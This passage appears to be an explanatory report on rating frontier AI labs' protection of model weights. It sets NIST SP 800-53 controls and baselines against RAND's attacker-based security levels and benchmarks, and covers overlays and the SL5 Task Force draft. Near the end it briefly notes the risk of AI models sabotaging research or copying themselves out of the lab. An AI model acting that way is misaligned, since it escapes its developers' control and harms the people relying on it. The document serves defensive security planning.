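# Federal control catalogs as a yardstick for frontier AI lab security

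## What federal control catalogs are and what they are asked to measure

A control catalog is a published list of safeguards, called controls, from which an organisation selects the ones its computer systems need. A control may be technical (encrypting a disk), physical (locking a server room) or organisational (screening new staff), and an assessor can check whether an organisation has it. The main American catalog is Special Publication 800-53 (SP 800-53) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Department of Commerce agency that writes security standards for the federal government. The catalog dates from 2005, and several other federal standards take their requirements from it.

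Frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, have to protect those models from theft, possibly by foreign governments. An assessor can rate that protection by counting how many controls from a federal catalog a lab has implemented, or by naming an attacker and estimating whether the lab would stop it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American nonprofit research organisation RAND (2024), takes the second approach and defines five security levels by the kind of operation each could likely thwart. Counting controls is easier and has a long history in government. Whether the count also indicates which attackers a lab could stop depends on what the catalog contains and what it was designed to do.

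### What a thief would take

The asset is a model's weights, a very large set of numbers that encode what the model can do. Training sets these numbers by adjusting them over a huge body of data. RAND concentrated on weights because all the costly ingredients of AI development go into producing them. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now several generations old. A thief avoids these costs, but running the stolen model takes computing power, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), and knowledge of the model's architecture, its structure before training. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might be able to work it out from them.

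A company can change a stolen password or revoke a stolen key, but it cannot disable stolen model weights. The copy works as well as the original and runs on the thief's machines, without the restrictions or monitoring that a lab applies to its customers. Once copies circulate, nobody can recall them. According to RAND, copies of a model that was among the most capable of its time had circulated this way at least once by 2024, and arguably twice. It cited a Meta language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

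States have reason to want weights because of the money and time they would save, and because of what the models may be able to do. Sella Nevo, a co-author of the RAND work, told VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that models could plausibly have "significant national security importance" within two years, and gave help with biological weapons as an example of misuse. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that weights can also reveal some of the methods behind them. Those methods are valuable in themselves. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months.

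There is indirect evidence of demand for model weights. In September 2026, three US agencies warned that six China-based AI firms had extracted capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The firms used distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another and requires no access to the weights. An actor that puts this much effort into imitating a model would presumably also value the weights themselves.

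The defender also has some advantages. Frontier weights take up terabytes, so moving them out of a building or across a network is harder to hide than passing on an idea. A lab can keep them on a few guarded servers, and most people who use a model never need to read the whole file. Controls on what crosses a network's boundary are therefore important, and SP 800-53 has many of them.

### How SP 800-53 is built

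Revision 5 of the catalog, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), sorts its controls into 20 families, each with a two-letter code, such as AC for access control, PS for personnel security and SC for system and communications protection. Each family consists of base controls, many of which have enhancements that make them stronger, more specific or more capable. An organisation cannot adopt an enhancement without its base control. For example, SC-7 is a base control in the SC family, and SC-7(10) is one of its enhancements. The numbers show the order in which NIST added the items, not their importance or strength.

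The current release, 5.2.0, has 1,014 active controls and enhancements, according to the *Full Rev5 Control Reference* from the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which clears cloud services for use by federal agencies. The control families differ greatly in size. System and communications protection has 139 items and access control has 131, while awareness and training has 15 and planning has 11. A plain count therefore gives system and communications protection about nine times the weight of awareness and training, though NIST did not choose that weighting.

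Many controls also contain blanks for the organisation to fill in, which NIST calls organisation-defined parameters. The organisation either writes in its own value, such as a time limit or a list of staff roles (an assignment), or picks from options that NIST supplies (a selection). It may base these values on law, policy, its mission or its own assessment of risk.

SC-7, boundary protection, has all of these parts. FedRAMP's *System and Communications Protection (SC)* reproduces the current text. The base control has three clauses:

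- monitor and control communications at the system's external interfaces and at key internal ones;
- place publicly accessible components on subnetworks that are separate from the internal network, either physically or logically (a selection);
- connect to outside networks only through managed interfaces, with boundary protection devices such as firewalls.

SC-7 has twenty-six active enhancements. SC-7(5) requires the organisation to block network traffic by default and allow it only by exception. SC-7(14) requires it to guard against unauthorised physical connections at interfaces it specifies. The enhancement most relevant to weight theft is SC-7(10), "prevent exfiltration", where exfiltration means the unauthorised removal of data. Its two clauses require the organisation to prevent the exfiltration of information and to conduct exfiltration tests at a frequency it defines.

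That last blank matters. A lab that tests every week and a lab that tests every three years can both record SC-7(10) as implemented. Now suppose a fault opens in the outbound filter the day after a test. One terabyte of weights, leaving at a steady 100 megabits per second, takes

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁸ bits per second = 80,000 seconds,

or about 22 hours. The thief has time enough under either schedule, unless some other control catches the transfer. The clause about prevention has a different difficulty. Taken literally it is absolute, and no organisation can promise that much; taken practically, it means prevention against somebody, and the text does not specify whom.

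Even a clause with no number in it can be read in several ways. FedRAMP used to say that providers should meet the second clause of SC-7 with subnets, which are one way of dividing a network, and it ruled out some common alternatives. It now accepts any technical means of logical separation, as long as all traffic that crosses is inspected and authorised. Myctrl.tools, a website for browsing controls, still lists the older reading among the requirements for the Defense Department's cloud impact levels. The same cloud network could therefore satisfy one reading and fail the other.

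### Baselines

Few organisations would need all 1,014 items. A companion volume, SP 800-53B, prescribes three starting sets, or baselines, for systems of low, moderate and high impact. As NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) explains, an agency first judges how much harm would follow if the system lost its confidentiality, its integrity or its availability. The worst of the three judgments settles the level:

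impact level = max(confidentiality, integrity, availability)

A server that stores frontier weights might rate low on availability because the lab has backups, but still count as a high-impact system because of the harm a leak would do.

The low baseline contains 149 controls and enhancements, the moderate 287 and the high 370, according to cyber.trackr.live's *Baseline coverage heat map*. The figure for the high baseline matches the one in myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5*. These figures hold for release 5.2.0. According to NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* (2016, updated since), the agency finalised that release on 27 August 2025, after an executive order on cybersecurity, and added three items to the catalog but changed no baseline.

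The high baseline includes 370 of the catalog's 1,014 items, or 36 per cent. Part of the remainder deals with privacy or with running a security programme as a whole, and NIST deliberately leaves it out of the security baselines. Much of the rest consists of additional security measures. For boundary protection, the low baseline includes only SC-7, the moderate adds five enhancements, and the high adds two more. None of them includes SC-7(10), the enhancement about preventing exfiltration, so an agency can implement the entire high baseline without adopting it. FedRAMP requires SC-7(10) of cloud providers only in Class D, its most demanding class, and even there lets the provider decide how often to run exfiltration tests.

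This is deliberate. NIST sets the baselines according to the harm a loss would cause, with only general assumptions about who might cause it. It lists several conditions the baselines do not address, including insiders who turn against the organisation, classified information, and advanced persistent threats, which are skilled and well-funded intruders who stay inside a network for a long time. Where any of these applies, NIST says additional controls from the catalog will probably be needed. At least two apply to a lab worried about a foreign intelligence service, so by NIST's account such a lab would start with the high baseline and probably need to add to it.

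Organisations turn a baseline into a finished set of controls by tailoring it. They may add controls, fill in the parameters, substitute one safeguard for another, or drop a control that does not fit, as long as they document the reason. A community whose members need the same changes can publish them as an overlay, and overlays for AI developers now exist. NIST maintains that organisations can use the catalog effectively against advanced persistent threats, and it contains many of the controls relevant to a lab facing a state attacker. But the lab has to select them, and a reader cannot tell from "we implement SP 800-53" which ones it selected.

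### The standards that descend from the catalog

SP 800-53 is mandatory for federal information systems, including those that contractors run on an agency's behalf. NIST encourages private companies to use it but does not require them to. Other government bodies have adapted the catalog for situations the original rules do not cover. Several adaptations protect controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is government information that is not classified but is restricted by law or policy.

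| Document | Relation to SP 800-53 | Who must follow it | What it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-171 | Confidentiality requirements condensed from the moderate baseline | Contractors and other non-federal bodies whose agreements with an agency call for it | CUI on their own systems |
| SP 800-172 | Stronger requirements on top of SP 800-171, aimed at advanced persistent threats | The same bodies, where an agency specifically asks for it | CUI tied to critical programmes or high-value assets |
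| CMMC (Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification) | Checks compliance: Level 2 uses SP 800-171, Level 3 adds part of SP 800-172 | Defence contractors, at the level their contract names | Contract information and, from Level 2, CUI |
| FedRAMP | Baselines with extra controls, guidance and some fixed parameters | Cloud providers that serve federal agencies | Federal information in commercial clouds |
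| CNSSI 1253 (an instruction of the Committee on National Security Systems) | Its own selection from the catalog | Operators of national security systems | Military, intelligence and classified systems |
| DoD Impact Level 6 | FedRAMP controls plus additions for classified systems | Cloud providers that host classified Defense Department data | Information up to Secret |

None of these documents settles the matter for a lab because, as the last column shows, they all protect the government's information or systems, and a lab's weights are ordinarily its own property. A lab that sells its model to agencies as a cloud service does come under FedRAMP, whose providers must follow SP 800-53, as the assessment firm Schellman notes. But the obligation applies to the service that handles federal data. The machines on which the lab trains its next model may lie outside that service's boundary, in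 which case the authorisation has no bearing on whether anyone can steal the new weights.

### Controls present, controls working, attackers stopped

RAND wanted labs and policymakers to share an understanding of "how an organization's security measures translate into actual security". The test for the catalogs is whether a lab that implements the listed controls resists the attacker. The answer depends partly on what a rating describes, and people use the same words for three different things.

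A rating may describe which controls a lab has in place. The assessor reads policies and settings, interviews staff, and confirms that the lab has, for example, an outbound filter and a schedule of exfiltration tests. The assessor then marks SC-7(10) as satisfied.

It may instead describe controls working, which someone can test by trying to send a large file through the filter and seeing whether the filter stops it. NIST calls this control effectiveness, the extent to which controls are correctly implemented, operate as intended, and produce the desired outcome in meeting the security requirements. This definition is demanding, but the outcome it refers to is meeting the requirements. If the requirements don't mention an attacker, an assessor can find every control fully effective without considering one.

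Finally, a rating may describe which attackers a lab would stop. Even if the filter works, a state's operatives could avoid it by recruiting an engineer who has legitimate access or tampering with a server before delivery. A claim that the lab would withstand them is a prediction, and the evidence for it has to come from past intrusions, testers who imitate real attackers, or expert judgment about what such attackers can do.

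A good or bad result on one of these does not guarantee the same result on the next. For example, weights on a disconnected machine in a guarded vault would lack many of the catalog's network controls, but they would probably be harder to steal than weights behind a well-documented firewall.

Public reports often don't specify which of the three they describe. On 4 December 2026, EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) relayed a Financial Times account of security reviews that put both companies at or just below level three on a five-level scale. "Highly vulnerable to nation-state hackers" is a claim about which attackers the companies can stop. The reviewers could have based their ratings on direct evidence of that, or they could have inspected the companies' controls and inferred which attackers those controls would stop.

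## How RAND defines security levels by the attacker they stop

A lab has reached a security level if it could probably defeat attacking operations up to a certain size, whatever safeguards it uses. RAND (2024) developed its levels in four steps. It described five sizes of operation, listed the ways an operation might reach a lab's model weights, estimated which operations could use each way, and chose defences for each level. An error in an early step carries through to the levels.

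Much of RAND's evidence came from expert opinion. RAND interviewed 32 people, including six government specialists in information security, six prominent figures from the security industry and two experts on insider threats. Of the other 18, 14 were senior staff at frontier AI labs, eight of them in security, and four had previously worked at such labs. Close to half the interviewees therefore worked for the companies that would have to pay for the defences, though they also knew best how those companies operate. The interviewees disagreed on some important points, and not all of them supported every recommendation.

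### Five sizes of operation

RAND calls its attacker categories operational capacities and numbers them OC1 to OC5. Each roughly describes the people, time, money and prior access an attacker has.

| Category | People and time | Budget up to | What the operation starts with | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyist hackers |
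| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Professional hackers working alone; able groups on low-priority attacks |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; or, for an insider, access to sensitive resources | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications | State-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
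| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

RAND's categories describe operations, and one intelligence agency can mount operations of different sizes. RAND estimates that the most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. A lab's exposure therefore depends on which states are interested in it and how highly they rank it as a target.

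Attacker budgets rise unevenly, by tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold to OC5. A $50 million operation exceeds the OC4 budget but is far below the OC5 budget, so a lab that could defeat it might still be well below SL5. Budget is also a poor guide to what a state can do. A working attack on the Chrome browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state that already has one can reuse it for much less, and RAND notes that states routinely maintain such tools.

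OC3 covers two very different attackers, a criminal group of ten professionals and a single disgruntled employee with system access. RAND grouped them because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, but the defences only partly overlap, so a lab that aims at SL3 has to adopt both sets. SL2's threat model excludes insiders, who are one of the biggest remaining risks for a lab at that level.

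### Thirty-eight ways to the weights

An attack vector is a method that brings an attacker closer to the weights. RAND lists 38 in nine categories: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, undermining the access control system, bypassing the main security system, attacks specific to AI, unusual access to data or networks (such as wiretaps), physical access, supply chain attacks, and human intelligence. Twelve of the 38 fall under physical access or human intelligence, which include bribing or threatening an employee, evading guards and sending in armed men.

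RAND found evidence that most of the attack vectors had been used successfully against a digital system. It kept a vector without such evidence if most of the experts who commented thought it immature but likely, or if several testified that attacks had happened without becoming public.

The experts then scored how feasible each vector is for each category, from 1 to 5. In RAND's key, a score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 per cent, 2 means 20 to 40 per cent, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80 per cent. The scores depend on several assumptions:

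- The attacker makes one attempt with one operation of the given size.
- The victim is an average technology company with only widely available protections, which RAND equates with SL1. If a vector is by nature an attack on one particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the victim has that defence.
- The attack succeeds if it directly helps the attacker to steal the weights, even if several other steps remain.
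- The attacker must be willing as well as able, given the cost and the risk.

An armed break-in scores 4 for OC5 but only 2 for OC4, even though OC4 operations have 100 people and state backing. The willingness condition may partly explain OC4's low score.

The published scores reflect what RAND calls the "center of mass" of expert opinion, not a mathematical average. Most experts commented on a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or verbal answers. RAND took the results back to the experts for correction and held workshops where they could argue in person. It overruled an expert only when the record contradicted the claim, for example when someone called an attack infeasible for a group that had already carried it out.

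### From scores to levels

The rule for placing defences is simple. A measure against a given vector belongs at the lowest security level whose attacker scores above 1 on that vector:

level of the measure = smallest *k* for which score(vector, OC*k*) > 1

One example is what RAND calls an organisational leverage attack, in which an adversary gains a financial or legal hold over a lab, perhaps through an investment that looks innocent, and later uses it to force access. An investor might promote a collaboration that gives a friendly institution legitimate access to the lab's systems. RAND scores this attack 1 for OC1 to OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. A score of 3 means that an OC4 operation would have a 40 to 60 per cent chance of making progress by this route against a company with ordinary protections. The defence belongs at SL4 because OC4 is the first level to score above 1. RAND lists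 the vetting of investors and others in positions of influence there, so a lab that aims only at SL3 can leave its investors unvetted.

Applied to the whole of RAND's table, the rule gives this distribution:

| Security level | Vectors that first score above 1 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | 10 | Social engineering (tricking employees), exposed credentials, less secure copies of the data |
| SL2 | 5 | Individual zero-days (flaws that the software's maker does not yet know of), compromised suppliers |
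| SL3 | 14 | Bribery, extortion, direct physical access, wiretaps |
| SL4 | 8 | Planted job candidates, armed break-ins, leverage through investors |
| SL5 | 1 | Military takeover |

By SL3 a lab should therefore have some defence against 29 of the 38 vectors. (RAND's text puts the number feasible only for OC4 or OC5 at eight, apparently leaving out the military takeover.)

The cut-off at 1 is generous to the defender, because a score of 1 can still mean a chance of nearly one in five. Suppose the true chance for a certain OC3 group is 10 per cent and ten such groups make independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is

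1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 per cent.

RAND points out that repeated attempts raise the total risk, but the rule takes account only of the single operation.

The scores determine the level at which defence against a vector begins, but RAND relied on experts' judgement to decide how strong that defence has to become. Only one vector first becomes feasible at OC5, yet RAND adds 17 measures at SL5. Nearly all of them strengthen the defence against attacks that smaller operations can already attempt but that an OC5 operation would carry out better. RAND acknowledges that it did not follow a strict formula and that it adjusted the lists over several rounds of consultation to account for interactions between measures and the need for several layers of defence.

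A more serious gap is that every score assumes the victim is a company at SL1. RAND gives no corresponding estimate for a lab that has adopted the SL3 or SL4 measures, which would be needed to show that the measures work. The claim that a given list of measures would probably stop an OC4 operation rests on the experts' opinion.

### The levels and their benchmarks

RAND defines the five levels as follows:

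- SL1: a system that can likely thwart amateur attempts (OC1).
- SL2: a system that can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts (OC2).
- SL3: a system that can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats (OC3).
- SL4: a system that can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4).
- SL5: a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of the operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities (OC5).

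RAND weakens its wording at the highest level, from "can likely" to "could plausibly be claimed to", and puts no number on "likely" or "most". Two assessors who agreed on every fact about a lab could disagree about its level if one took "likely" to mean 60 per cent and the other took it to mean 90.

For each level, RAND also gives a benchmark, a list of the measures it estimates a system needs at minimum. The benchmarks are cumulative, so a lab at SL4 also has every measure from SL1 to SL3. Besides protection of the weights themselves, each benchmark covers areas such as passwords, software updates, suppliers, staff screening and the size of the security team. The SL3 benchmark includes a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 per cent of the organisation's headcount, whichever is larger, and one of them has first-hand experience with state-level attackers. At SL4 the team has about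 100 people, at least ten of them with such experience.

The requirements for storing weights get stricter from SL1 to SL2. At SL1, a lab encrypts the weights as best it can, with keys of at least 128 bits, and trusts employees to keep sensitive data on company systems. At SL2, the lab stores the weights only on servers, never on laptops, and encrypts them with 256-bit keys held in a key management system. Researchers may still copy the weights within the network, but every copy must have the same protections, and the lab either blocks copies without those protections or regularly searches for such copies.

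At SL3 employees can no longer make copies for themselves. The weights sit in a few centrally managed places, on machines that do nothing less secure, and even authorised staff lose the ability to read the file directly. They work through restricted interfaces instead. RAND offers three designs:

- The security team reviews a small set of functions, such as running the model on text, and certifies that they are hard to abuse for extracting the weights.
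- Researchers run whatever code they like next to the weights, but the environment limits its total output, for instance to less than 1 per cent of the weights' size a year.
- Researchers work freely in a room without network connections, and nobody carries electronic devices in or out.

Much existing software for debugging models and studying their internal workings gives users full access to the weights and satisfies none of the three.

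SL4 moves the limit into hardware. The weights sit in a physically separate setup, and every continuous connection out of it passes through equipment that cannot carry more than a set amount, such as a cable of low bandwidth. RAND suggests a total of 5 per cent of the weights' size a year. For a one-terabyte model that is 50 gigabytes, or

4 × 10¹¹ bits ÷ 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 12,700 bits per second.

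At this rate, a terabyte would take 20 years to leave, compared with 22 hours over a 100-megabit connection. But a thief may not need all of it. A version that keeps only four bits of each weight can still perform decently, and in models built from many specialised parts, a quarter of the weights may be enough to give dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore advises labs to assume, when they set such limits, that the useful content is at least ten times smaller than the file. If a lab bases its limit on the full file size, a thief could take the useful content in two years instead of 20.

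At SL5, the lab must keep the weights either on a completely isolated network or inside a device modelled on the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant box that uses cryptographic keys without releasing them. On the isolated network, several people must approve anything that leaves, and no more than 50 gigabytes can leave in a month by any route. The device would run and fine-tune the model but could not output the weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024 and concluded that SL5 was not yet achievable. Others have since begun to draft a standard for SL5.

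For the same one-terabyte model, the SL5 limit of 50 gigabytes a month is twelve times the SL4 allowance. The SL4 limit applies to continuous connections, while the SL5 limit includes drives and documents that people carry out after a review. But RAND did not calculate these limits, and it says that setting the SL4 threshold more accurately would take more research, so a lab should probably treat all such figures as starting points.

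### Where federal standards enter

Neither the chapters that set out the levels nor Appendix B, which describes every measure in full, mentions SP 800-53. RAND does draw on several other federal documents, some of which descend from it:

| Level | Federal material in the benchmark |
|---|---|
| SL1 | "Traditional" stage of the Zero Trust Maturity Model |
| SL2 | "Initial" stage of the same model; NIST's Secure Software Development Framework |
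| SL3 | "Advanced" stage; SP 800-171 or equivalent; in future, CMMC Level 3; federal guides on insider threats |
| SL4 | "Optimal" stage; controls commensurate with FedRAMP High; screening on the pattern of the National Insider Threat Policy and of the programme for personnel who work with nuclear weapons |
| SL5 | Protection equivalent to that for Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information |

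The Zero Trust Maturity Model comes from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). "Zero trust" means that a user or device is not trusted merely because it is inside the network.

The benchmarks thus draw on the catalog indirectly, mainly through SP 800-171, CMMC and FedRAMP. RAND wrote "in future" because the Defense Department was still defining CMMC Level 3 at the time. RAND expected the finished requirements to be useful against persistent non-state attackers.

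In each case RAND borrows the security measures but does not require a lab to have a CMMC assessment at SL3, FedRAMP certification at SL4, or government accreditation at SL5. RAND also states, for both SP 800-171 and CMMC, that the benchmarks are not a standard and serve only to calibrate measures against outcomes.

The borrowed standards are a small part of RAND's levels. SL3 adds about 40 measures to those of SL2, including SP 800-171, and SL4 adds about 40 more, including FedRAMP High. RAND's experts therefore judge that a contractor that fully complies with SP 800-171 still lacks most of what it would need to stop a criminal syndicate or a hostile employee from stealing weights. The restricted interfaces, advanced red-teaming and two independent layers of defence are separate items on the list. The items are also awkward to count because they vary in size. One can bring in an entire federal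 standard, while another only requires the lab to keep a register of risks.

RAND could have organized its list by the federal NIST Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to managing cyber risk that many of its interviewees knew well. It instead chose categories specific to AI, such as weight storage and permitted interfaces, because it thought they would be clearer. Appendix B lists the NIST category codes beside RAND's own.

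General security frameworks have moved away from fixed levels like RAND's and towards letting each organisation define its own requirements. RAND considers that reasonable, perhaps even beneficial, for a company that mainly risks its own money. But two companies following the same flexible framework can reach very different ideas of what is secure, and if a theft would harm the public, the public has a stake in which idea is right. Fixed levels make it possible to compare the two companies' security. They can also lead a company to focus on someone else's list instead of its own weaknesses, so RAND calls its benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and wants them to inform a security team's decisions without replacing them.

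### Two meanings of "at SL3"

The levels and the benchmarks share their names, so "this lab is at SL3" can mean either that the lab has the measures on the SL3 list and the lists below it, or that it would likely stop an OC3 operation. RAND defines SL3 in the second sense. It helps to say that a lab *meets the SL3 benchmark* in the first case and *achieves SL3* in the second.

A lab can meet the benchmark for a security level without achieving that level. RAND gives the example of a system whose security is comprehensive except that a less secure copy of the weights exists somewhere else. A thief can take that copy however strong the other defences are, and an assessor who checks the lab against the benchmark might miss it. More generally, extra spending on defences against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another, since each category can be a separate route to the weights.

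A lab can also achieve the level without meeting the benchmark. The SL3 list includes honeypots, which are decoys such as a fake copy of the weights that raises an alarm when someone opens it. RAND notes that many experts think honeypots are ineffective. A lab that omits only honeypots fails the benchmark, but it is almost as likely to stop a criminal syndicate as one that meets it. A lab that instead lets 500 engineers read the weights directly may also miss only a few items, but it is much less likely to stop the syndicate. Both labs fail the benchmark, and counting the measures each has in place would give them similar scores.

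Meeting the benchmark is therefore evidence that a lab has reached the level, and falling short is evidence that it hasn't, but neither is proof. RAND says that an organisation's best arrangement may differ from the benchmark, and that the comparison is most helpful for noticing when a lab consistently falls short of what experts expect, as opposed to reaching similar goals in a slightly different way. RAND also concedes that judging which real systems conform to the requirements is difficult and "even controversial". The same difficulty applies to a published rating of a named lab, whichever meaning of the level the rating uses.

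Some of the listed measures test whether the defenses stop an attack. At SL2, an accredited outside firm tries to break in before the lab considers the system secure. At SL3, an elite external team gets substantial funding, the system's design and code, and an employee's credentials, so that it can imitate an insider. At SL4, software inside the protected setup continually tries to send data to the internet. A lab that has run these tests and fixed the problems they exposed knows something about which attackers it could stop, but an outsider would learn much less from a record showing only that the lab has an annual test.

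An even stricter rule requires independent layers of security, each of which must, in the security team's judgement, keep the weights safe even if every other layer has failed completely. RAND requires two such layers for SL3, four for SL4 and eight for SL5. Testers attack each layer separately, and if one fails, the lab counts the whole system as failed. The layers are meant to withstand attackers who hold many zero-days. An attacker with two may get through one or two barriers before the defenders notice, but an attacker with fifty can also disable the monitoring software that would have alerted them.

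### What the experts disagreed about

The experts' views on feasibility converged for OC1 to OC3, the attackers who matter least here, and diverged for OC4 and OC5. They also broadly agreed on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2. At SL3 they disagreed about details, with some wanting the bar slightly higher and others slightly lower. At SL4 and SL5, RAND reports that they disagreed about fundamentals. Some thought the SL3 benchmark would already keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could ever be much of an obstacle to an OC5 operation.

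SL4 and SL5 waste a great deal of money if the first extreme is right, while no lab can achieve SL5 if the other is. RAND's benchmarks fall between these two incompatible views, but that doesn't mean they are close to the truth. For state attackers, the levels are much less certain than the numbering from 1 to 5 suggests.

Experts also disagreed about particular defences. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a lab cuts the number of people with access to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. The SL3 benchmark is a compromise that allows up to 100 people to run arbitrary code under output limits, 50 to work on an isolated network with direct access, and 20 to make copies. Output limits, the core of the SL4 storage rules, divided the experts too. Some considered them extremely useful, with almost no drawbacks, while others thought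 them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

The experts RAND interviewed agreed more readily on which measures belong in a benchmark than on which matter most. RAND records strong agreement only on the value of modern, well-implemented security foundations and of confidential computing, in which the processor keeps data encrypted except inside a protected area of its own hardware. The experts thought confidential computing was a major improvement, though not yet ready for production in 2024. An assessor who wanted to score a lab by weighting the remaining measures by importance would get little guidance from the interviews.

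Another weakness is that the evidence on state attacks is incomplete. RAND assumes that states use attack vectors unknown to the security community. It points out that the public record covers only part of what happens, and several of its national security interviewees said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. An estimate based only on detected attacks would therefore be too low. The levels also assume that the attacking government is foreign and acts in secret. A lab would have a much harder time defending itself if its own government were willing to use its power against it.

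The scores are also estimates from 2024. RAND marked seven vectors as liable to change very rapidly: the five specific to AI, social engineering, and password cracking. It expected AI tools to help attackers early on with targeted phishing emails. Since a vector's scores determine the security level at which its defences begin, attackers with better AI could move some measures to lower levels.

Even so, RAND had practical reasons for publishing levels. Several AI companies had already promised to match their security to the risks of their models, but they often named the attackers they would keep out without concrete plans for doing so. Governments wanted to discuss these promises with them, which requires a scale of attackers, even a crude one, and a shared estimate of what each step requires. RAND published the resources and scores behind each category so that readers who disagree with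 an estimate can change it and work out what follows.

It also drew conclusions that do not depend on the disputed upper levels. Its RAND summary lists priorities that most labs could achieve within about a year, such as gathering all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access, and hiring outside teams that can realistically imitate the relevant attackers. At the top of the scale, according to the summary, nobody could yet protect a model that interacts with the internet against the most capable attackers, and developing and deploying the missing defences might take five years.

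### How the approach spread

In July 2026, RAND extended the method from weights to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the five operational capacities, identified 44 attack vectors and defined five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, each with its own benchmark. A lab can choose different levels for different assets, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.

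Insights need quite different defences, because an engineer can explain a training technique over dinner and limits on network output do little to prevent that. The new benchmarks rely mainly on compartmentalisation, dividing information among people and systems so that few of them have the whole. In the study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, participants rated human routes as highly feasible for attackers of every size, including OC1. The researchers call their framework "descriptive rather than prescriptive" and leave the choice of attacker to others. They describe the protection a lab would probably need once that choice is made.

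The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) also defines security by the attackers it should stop. AI companies can use this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, a company that signs sets a security goal specifying the threat actors its protections should withstand. These include insiders and outsiders who do not work for a state, roughly the attackers in OC3, along with any others the company expects. The company then has to find safeguards good enough to stop them.

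## How NIST SP 800-53 has been adapted to frontier AI developers

Once a lab has decided which attackers it wants to stop, it needs requirements that engineers can build to and assessors can check. RAND did not offer its benchmarks as a standard, and the European code leaves each company to choose its own safeguards. Two groups are writing overlays for SP 800-53 to supply such requirements, though their results differ a good deal. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that includes security staff from frontier labs, has drafted a standard for defending against the strongest attackers on RAND's scale. NIST is adapting the catalog for organisations that use or develop many kinds of AI.

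### How an overlay is made

An overlay is usually a baseline tailored for a whole community. NIST allows overlays to modify the controls themselves and include guidance for the people who will implement them. An overlay can also take its controls directly from the catalog, without a baseline, as NIST (2026) notes in an outline of its own AI overlays.

NIST's control AC-3(2), for example, requires two people to approve certain commands that the organisation chooses. None of NIST's three security baselines includes it, so an overlay for AI labs has to add it, as the Task Force's draft does. The draft guides labs to choose operations on protected models and on the cryptographic keys that protect them. It also requires at least one of the two people to come from the lab's most heavily vetted group. The draft prints its additions below NIST's text, so readers can see what has changed.

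NIST's planned format records more about each change. Each entry shows whether the moderate baseline already contains the control, which stages of a model's life it applies to, what is assumed to be in place already, and which known attacks it addresses.

### A standard for the strongest attackers

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) try to turn RAND's definition of SL5 into requirements. They published version 0.1 as a preliminary draft in March 2026, and a web copy updated on 4 June still has the same version number.

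The Task Force began work in March 2025. Its technical group has about 100 members, including security engineers from the labs, government specialists and data centre companies. The draft's acknowledgements include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency (NSA), with a note that being listed does not imply endorsement.

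The Task Force wants labs to have the option of operating at SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch within six months of deciding to, but it does not ask them to operate at that level today. Version 0.1 therefore covers only what a lab must arrange years ahead, such as buildings, chips and vetted staff. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Task Force says this is urgent because labs, on their present course, will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

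The attacker in the draft is RAND's OC5, a leading state's top-priority operation with a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft is mainly concerned with a lab that has nearly automated its own AI research. It predicts that such a lab would gain more from using its best models internally than from selling access to them. The whole design depends on this prediction because the standard keeps those models off the internet. A lab that earned most of its income by serving its best model to the public would find the standard very hard to adopt.

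Besides model weights, the draft covers research and software that would help a rival build a comparable model, the data that goes into models (which an attacker could poison) and the models' outputs (which an attacker could use for distillation). It aims to preserve integrity and availability as well as confidentiality, so it covers both sabotage and theft. It also includes the risk that AI models might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the lab. The draft treats such a model as a kind of insider, against which many of the same defences should help, but version 0.1 contains no measures specific to this risk.

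### Why the authors chose SP 800-53

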